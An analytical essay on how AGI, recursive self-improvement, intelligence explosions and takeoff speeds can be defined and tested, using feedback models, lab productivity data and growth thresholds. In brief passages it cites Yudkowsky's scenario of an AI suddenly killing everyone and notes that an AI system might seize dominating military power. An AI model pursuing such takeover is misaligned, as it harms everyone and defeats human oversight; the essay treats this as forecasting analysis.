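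Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. Other writers in Cunningham's survey describe the automated researcher more precisely. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, for example, require AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. An outsider with access to the company could check whether its AI meets this requirement.

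Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary just as much. Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also in the survey, say a software intelligence explosion occurs when better software alone compresses several years of AI progress into one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. If AI made five years of progress in 2029 through software alone and then stalled a little above human level, that could count as an explosion under Ho and Whitfill's definition but not under the other two.

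### What a share of code measures

The best public evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from the companies doing that research. Favaro and Clark report that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

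Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released these figures. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in them along with many sincere beliefs, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. But Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

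We can't infer how much AI speeds up research from the share of code it writes, even if that share is measured accurately. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI takes over all of it and does it instantly. They would then finish a project in 60 percent of the time, so they would work about 1.7 times as fast. If they had spent only 10 percent of their time on code, they would work about 1.1 times as fast, even though AI would still write all the code. Compilers, which translate programmers' text into machine instructions, have long produced nearly all the machine code that computers run, but nobody concludes that compilers do nearly all the research.

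Anthropic also published evidence that comes closer to research. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using its model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Favaro and Clark think is somewhat too high. Anthropic also tests each Claude model on making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The 52-fold result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was, so it is weak evidence of how much Claude could speed up real training runs.

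Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

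In another project, agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

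Together, these results strongly suggest that AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark also write that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, a conservative reading of their evidence implies "compounding acceleration", but their evidence doesn't establish this. If AI makes a laboratory four times as fast and its speed then stays constant, progress is faster but no longer accelerating. For gains to compound, the better models from faster research must speed up research again, by enough to keep progress accelerating.

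### When feedback accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues try to specify how much self-improvement is enough. They avoid the term "RSI" because people use it inconsistently. Instead, they ask when AI progress would show *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

The central quantity in these definitions is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a laboratory needs less computation to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

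They use elasticities to describe feedback. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3 percent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

The basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms directly affect the discovery of new ones. Past discoveries may give researchers something to build on, or leave them only the harder problems. Let *a* be the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to efficiency through this loop. Economists find values well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors.

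The other loop, which the authors call the core feedback loop, runs through the AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, with elasticity *b*, and more capable AI makes discoveries faster, with elasticity *c*. The strength of this loop is *b* × *c*, because a change has to pass through both steps. Progress accelerates by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the rate of discovery divided by the current level of efficiency. When efficiency rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises if discovery increases by more than 1 percent and falls if it increases by less. If discovery increases by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, which the paper calls a knife-edge case because any small deviation ends it.

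In an invented laboratory where *a* is 0.6 and *b* and *c* are both 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85, so progress fizzles out, meaning that efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. After ten doublings, the growth rate is about 35 percent of what it was at the start.

Now suppose the laboratory's AI becomes a better researcher, so that *c* rises to 1.0. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. After ten doublings the growth rate is twice what it was. If the first doubling takes a year and the elasticities never change, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and the model reaches infinity after about 15 years. No real laboratory would do that, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change along the way. For instance, AI may be able to improve only some algorithms, which could produce what they call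 a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of the computing and AI reduces the computing one of them needs to almost nothing, total efficiency doubles and then stalls, however much more AI improves that process.

The basic model leaves out revenue. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. This economic loop could make progress accelerate even if *a* + *b* × *c* stayed below one. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether a claim about self-improvement covers software alone or also the chips and other resources that AI revenue buys.

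### Fifteen percent or nine

There is almost no direct evidence about how much more research a laboratory produces when its AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large this effect would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, and compare that with a rough estimate of its actual size.

They first estimate the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the computing that companies use for experiments, so they put the return at about one. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same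 amount.

The process therefore sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. A doubling adds 4.5 points, so each point must increase research effort by roughly 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

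To estimate the actual figure, they start from the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, and its staff later reported the fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. This is less than 15 percent, so they conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

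The METR note calls this calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and small changes to it can reverse the answer. Some corrections would lower the 9 percent. The fourfold gain is the staff's own guess and is probably too high. It is also a gain in people's output, and human labour is only one input to research.

Other corrections would raise the estimate. Nine percent is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, then each of the last eight raised productivity by about 16 percent, just over the threshold.

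The threshold is no more certain. The tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that covers the whole process of making a model and puts the gain at tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold, and outsiders can't tell by how much because they don't know what OpenAI spends on each input.

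The comparison of 15 with 9 therefore does not prove that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way. It is valuable because it shows which figures the companies should publish. The paper asks for the training compute of models since 2024, research spending broken down into staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. It also calls for a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen by lot, leave the others with the previous model for a few months, and compare their progress. A cheaper substitute for some of this would be to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

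With such data, claims about self-improvement become easy to falsify. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027, a model that is one point better will raise research productivity at Anthropic by at least 15 percent. If a trial then found an increase of only 5 percent, the prediction would be false.

### Would it last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that even if growth accelerates for a while, it will not do so for long enough to reach that point. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

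One obstacle to recursive self-improvement is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent so much more on it. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI systems that do research will face it too.

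The economists' model already allows for this. Harder ideas lower *a*, and the question is whether AI adds research effort fast enough to compensate. Some evidence supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but had nearly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human experts kept producing results. The experiment covered one kind of task, and the agents' results came from a single run.

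Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Favaro and Clark accept this principle and report that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much code. They suggest that organisations may get better at finding and removing such bottlenecks, which is more plausible for code review than for building a chip factory.

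Another objection is that physics limits how far machines can improve. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Chalmers agrees that there are physical limits, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. Such limits would prevent an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense only if they fell below AI++, and we don't know where they are.

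Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs have received exponentially more computing power over the decades, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen only linearly. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chess programs have therefore improved linearly on one reasonable scale and exponentially on another, and anyone who predicts or denies accelerating growth in intelligence has to specify the scale.

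I think Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger than any of these general reasons. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad calls this evidence "local rather than global" because it comes from a single, early point in history, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the difference was small, and points out that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. Chalmers had already conceded that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but argued that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

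Thorstad's criticism also applies to the figures the companies published after he wrote. If a trial at Anthropic in 2027 found a gain of 20 percent per point, it would show that feedback was strong enough at that level of capability, but not that feedback would still be strong enough 50 points later.

### How long each round takes

Ord uses mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, which limits what both sides can claim. He notes that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with the next one. He calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*.

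If the generation time never falls below three months, at most twelve rounds fit into three years. If every round makes AI ten times as capable, the total gain is a trillionfold, which is still finite. Any larger finite gain per round would also give a finite total. In Ord's model, capabilities can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

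If the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, they all fit into four years. Capabilities then reach infinity within that time if the gains add up without limit, as they do even when every round adds the same amount. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, and capabilities never reach infinity however much each round adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring the time per round arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

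This is a serious problem for predictions of an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense, but much less of one for Good or Chalmers, whose arguments did not depend on infinite growth. Ord adds that most people who use such equations don't expect them to hold all the way to infinity. He does not find the result reassuring, because if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

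Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future course of the feedback. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but still might not be heading for infinity. The elasticity still provides some evidence, for an explosion if it is above one and against an explosion if it is below one.

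Forecasters can avoid the difficulty by predicting something finite. A prediction that AI progress is heading for a singularity may be impossible to check before the fact, but two years of records could refute a prediction that algorithmic efficiency will rise a thousandfold between 2028 and 2030 at a laboratory that adds no staff or chips. Forecasters also need to choose the measure carefully. Ord points out that METR's measure of task length could go to infinity if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

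### Each without the other

People who define AGI by self-improvement assume that general ability and self-improvement come together. They need not.

AGI could exist without RSI, unless RSI is defined weakly enough to include any feedback at all. A system that meets Legg's definition can do the cognitive things that people typically do, and people typically can't improve a frontier AI model. Even a system as good as the best AI researchers might not set off an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company with such AI has in effect gained a new supply of researchers at the usual wage. If *a* + *b* × *c* is 0.85, progress will still fizzle out unless the company keeps adding to its inputs. The law might also require the company to keep people in charge.

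RSI could also exist without AGI. An AI might double the efficiency of its own training every month and still be unable to run a shop. Chalmers noted that a system far below human intelligence overall could start the process if it could design a better system. The ability that grows might be programming, and other abilities would grow with it only as far as they depend on it. Cunningham and colleagues' model separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. They expect narrow acceleration to come first, in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics.

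If AGI is defined by RSI, then this AI is AGI, and a system that can do every job in the economy except AI research is not. It seems better to define AGI some other way and treat "AGI will lead to self-sustaining acceleration" as a prediction. To test it, a laboratory could take a system that has passed Legg's test, hold its own staff and chips constant, and see whether the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises over the next three years. No company is likely to hold its chips constant for that long, so researchers would have to estimate how much of any acceleration came from the extra chips.

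A narrow acceleration might be hard to notice from outside, because algorithms could improve faster every month at a few companies while wages and output elsewhere barely changed.

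## Definitions based on sudden, world-altering change

Some people define AGI, or its arrival, by an upheaval that everyone can see, so self-improvement that stays inside a few companies would not meet their definition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave this upheaval its best-known name, the Singularity, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, through computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. Progress would then speed up enormously, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

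Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Whether we would have to discard our models is harder to check because it depends on whose models they are. If world output grew by 20 percent next year, most economists would have to discard their models, but any who had predicted that growth could keep theirs.

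Researchers at the foundation Open Philanthropy popularised a definition of transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't require superhuman minds, so a collection of narrow tools could qualify if its effects were large enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* concerns the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, which leaves a takeoff of three weeks without a category.

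### Size, speed and warning

People who predict an upheaval often claim that the change will be large, that it will be fast, and that it will come with little warning. Each claim can be true without the others. The Industrial Revolution was one of the largest changes in history, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their AI Snake Oil essay that annual growth during it averaged below 3 percent. Even a small increase in growth has a large effect if it lasts, since an extra 1.5 percentage points a year would leave output about twice as high after fifty years as it would otherwise have been. The impact of an asteroid that astronomers had tracked for decades would be a large and sudden change with plenty of warning.

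Transformative AI is defined by the size of the change it causes, and Bostrom's categories concern the speed of change. Vinge made claims about both, and about whether people would see the change coming. He thought the Singularity would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the event setting it off would "likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved. If AI remade the world over the next forty years, he would have been right about the size of the change but wrong about its speed.

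### Growth rates as a test

Most attempts to measure the upheaval use world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Cunningham's survey lists several thresholds. In 2021, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. The same year, the economist William Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) require world output, adjusted for inflation, to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year.

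Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold resembles Davidson's but excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output from 100 to 75 and output returned to 100 a year later, that 33 percent growth would count as explosive under Davidson's definition. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition would require output to reach 130, which is 30 percent above its previous peak.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expected a slow takeoff, and a similar pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A slow takeoff by his definition could be over within ten years, so Bostrom would call it moderate.

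Doubling times can be converted into growth rates to compare these thresholds. An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, so one that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. The table also includes economist Robin Hanson's 2008 prediction that after a singularity the world economy would soon double every week to every month.

| Benchmark | Growth per year | Time to double |
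|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent years | about 3% | about 23 years |
| Christiano's eight-year doubling | 9% | 8 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus's Singularity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson's singularity, at its slowest | about 410,000% | 1 month |

Christiano defined a fast takeoff as the absence of a slow one, so even a world that grows at 3 percent forever has a fast takeoff, because its output never doubles in four years. The test therefore only makes sense for settling disputes among people who agree that output will one day double within a year.

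AI Impacts applied the general form of the test to history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the test. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have precedents, but the output figures for them are very rough.

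Gradual progress in AI can also produce a fast takeoff in his sense. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but contributes too little to notice until shortly before it takes over. A reply calculates how quickly AI's contribution would have to grow for a fast takeoff. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and AI produces more of the same goods. If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI's output rose from about 1 unit to 100, so the total rose from about 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would complete that four-year doubling, and the takeoff would be slow.

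If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from 12.5 to 125. The total had grown by only about an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast, even though progress is equally smooth in both cases.

### What AI has added so far

None of these thresholds is close to being met. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. It estimates that the boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent when the rise in the stock market that came with it is included.

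These figures are changes in the level of GDP, whereas the thresholds are annual growth rates. A gain of 0.6 percent, spread over the period since the boom began in mid-2024, is roughly 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. World growth would have to rise by about 16 points, more than fifty times as much, to reach 19 percent. In Furman's most expansive scenario, in which data-centre spending keeps climbing, the buildout alone would raise GDP by about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028.

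The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Data-centre spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American GDP. They do add to world output, which Christiano and Davidson measure. But total US spending on data centres and their equipment, now roughly $840 billion a year, is less than 1 percent of world output.

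An earlier figure from Furman sounded far more dramatic. Fortune (2025) reported his calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only 4 percent of GDP. Furman warned that the economy would probably have grown even without the boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries. The 2026 estimate allows for that growth, while the 92 percent figure does not.

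Furman says in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its assumptions can understate them. But even an effect five times his estimate would add only about 1.5 points a year.

Furman measured the effect of spending on AI and of higher share prices. He left out any work that AI does better or more cheaply than people, and described the signs he found of such work as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity so far. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI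 had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

Anyone who claimed in December 2026 that explosive growth had already begun would be wrong by every threshold in the table.

### When the tests give a verdict

Growth thresholds are clear, but they can be confirmed only after the economy has changed. Suppose world growth is 3 percent in 2026 and the rate rises by half every year. It would reach about 10 percent in 2029, pass Nordhaus's threshold in 2031 at 23 percent, and pass Davidson's in 2032 at 34 percent. The four-year doubling would be complete only at the end of 2032, so nobody could say for certain before then that the takeoff had been slow. Output would first double within a year around 2035. Statisticians would publish the figures some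 months after each of these events and then revise them.

Christiano's test might never be settled if the change were sudden. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long written debate about the test, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly "falls over dead in 3 seconds", killed by an AI with other uses for the planet. He was willing to predict that output would not double over four years before that happened. Such a doubling could prove him wrong while everyone was still alive, but if his prediction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

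Measuring world output can also fail to detect an upheaval. For example, a government or an AI system might gain enough military power to dominate everyone else while output grew at its usual rate.

People who want an answer before the upheaval have to ask what each view predicts for the years leading up to it. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. He therefore expected very powerful AI to emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". He would be wrong if people built such an AI while the economy was growing as usual.

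Yudkowsky argued that a slightly worse system can have a much smaller effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one but produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human brain machinery, he wrote, but less than 10 percent of our effect on the environment. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people building AI will try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky thought this gave no reason to expect that nearly as useful systems would come before general intelligence.

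Researchers could test part of this disagreement now by checking how the usefulness of AI in a particular field changes as its abilities improve. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He judged the second version good enough to start replacing other methods, but not the first. A similar jump in most fields would support him, while a steady rise in revenue and hours saved with each new model would support Christiano. Ordinary growth in world output does little to decide between them, because Christiano did not expect the four-year doubling to start until AI was much more powerful.

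Vinge also expected signs that the Singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Unusually, he also described what to expect if the Singularity was not coming. Improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but chips kept getting more powerful by doing more calculations at once. Vinge had not said which measure of performance he meant, so the result could be cited as evidence either for or against a coming Singularity.

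Davidson has proposed a measure that would give an earlier answer than output does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. If AI could do 20 percent of jobs in 2028 and only 40 percent in 2032, the prediction would have failed, regardless of economic growth. However, someone has to decide which jobs AI "can do", and OpenAI's charter definition has the same problem.

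### The comparison with the bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to expect an upheaval when AGI arrives. They believe many people picture AGI as something like the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project for two reasons. The explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb had an immediate impact, because it helped to end the Second World War quickly and changed the balance of power between countries.

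Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will have neither property. AI can improve without crossing any threshold of special significance, so there is nothing like an explosion to observe. They point to the reception of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI and others saw only marginal improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that these people were thinking of different kinds of work, and that the gap between a model's general capabilities and its practical usefulness varies greatly from one kind to another.

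If AGI is defined by what a system can do, this is a good argument against expecting its arrival to be obvious. It doesn't refute people who define AGI by the upheaval it causes, who can reply that if anyone still has to ask whether AGI has arrived, it hasn't. By their definition, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra was wrong. Vinge expected us to be in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the Singularity, or even a day or two, but three months after the announcement, the world economy was still growing at an ordinary rate.

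AI affects the economy only when people use it, and first they have to develop products, train staff, reorganise firms, and settle on laws and norms. This diffusion took decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades for AI too. They add that the invention of steam power didn't create an industrial revolution in the Roman Empire. They also doubt that AI will produce even 10 percent annual growth, because the sectors that improve least will hold back the rest.

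Their view would be wrong if AI pushed world growth above 20 percent within five years of being able to do most jobs. In the meantime, both they and Yudkowsky predict slow growth, so slow growth alone would not show which view is right.

### If AI could do the work of diffusion

People had to redesign factories around electric motors, which took a long time. AI might be able to do some of this work itself, by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, training the staff and planning the reorganisation. The better it became at this, the faster it would spread, and the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to its pace. Entrepreneurs could also start new firms around AI, which would have no old habits to change.

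Yudkowsky noted that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait for one is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". He expected such delays to continue until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers that firms can use without careful testing and integration. They also think that firms and governments can and should keep AI from acting without human oversight. An AI could draft an application to a drug regulator in an hour, but the regulator would still decide how long to spend reviewing it. AI companies have run into similar obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Better AI could have improved the plans,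 but local residents might still have objected.

AI can probably shorten the parts of diffusion that consist of skilled work, but there is a dispute over how much of the delay those parts account for. Data on adoption could settle much of this dispute. For each of several hundred tasks, researchers could record when an AI first did the task reliably in a trial and when half of the firms that need the task done were routinely using AI for it. If AI speeds up its own diffusion, the gap between those dates should shrink with each generation of models. If the gap stays at ten years or more even for AI that can manage its own introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

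Comparing industries would help show the cause. If adoption sped up in advertising, where firms need few permissions, but not in medicine, the remaining delay would probably come from rules rather than a shortage of skilled work. Researchers could also randomly assign some firms to let AI agents manage the introduction of a new system while others relied on consultants. Faster adoption would still not prove that AI was raising output. To show that, Cunningham and colleagues ask for data linking AI use on particular tasks to the output of firms and sectors.

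### A proof in 88 hours

AI has already changed one field, mathematics, greatly and quickly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its unreleased systems that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow can break down in a finite time. It included a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive, "but not without controversy".

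The system needed 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about a century of non-stop work. The newspaper reported that some mathematicians were excited and others worried that AI would weaken human understanding. OpenAI had not released the system, so outsiders could not have predicted the result by testing it beforehand.

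World output did not visibly change, and there was little reason to expect it to. Few people work in mathematics, and knowing that the equations can break down does not by itself improve aircraft or weather forecasts. The proof would hardly show up in national statistics anyway, because it has no market price and statisticians usually value a company's in-house research by what it cost. If AI makes proofs cheaper, their recorded value can fall.

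The proof is evidence against the view that a large increase in what AI can do must quickly produce a large increase in output. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that producing new findings is not the real bottleneck in science, and this case fits their view. Carollo and colleagues instead see the proof as a sign that AI is already speeding up research, which could raise productivity later.

A leap in mathematics without an economic upheaval is weaker evidence about AI that can do most kinds of work. A proof is unusually easy to put to use, because a computer can check it and other mathematicians can build on it the same day, without a licence or a trial. Most other work is harder to check. The people who expect an upheaval predicted a change in the whole economy, so one leap in mathematics does not count heavily against them. Stronger evidence against them would be similar leaps in engineering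 and drug design, with output still growing at 3 percent ten years later.

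## Definitions based on tests, and how GPT-6 Astra fared against them

Several groups have defined AGI by tests that researchers can run on a single system, so that people can disprove a false claim of AGI without waiting for growth statistics. When two leading executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, others could check the claim against these tests.

### Ten abilities and five levels

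*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, gives a detailed scoring system for whether an AI is as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It covers ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10 percent of the score, and the tests are adapted from ones psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. The models did well on knowledge and very badly on storing long-term memories.

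Under this definition, only a system with full marks is AGI, so falling short on any one of the ten abilities refutes the claim that a system qualifies. The total score is less informative, because a system could score 90 percent by being slightly worse than an educated adult at all ten abilities, or by equaling an educated adult at nine of them and remembering nothing from one day to the next.

Tests designed for people may also miss gaps that only a machine would have. Psychologists have little reason to test for abilities that every healthy adult has, so an AI might lack one of them and still get full marks.

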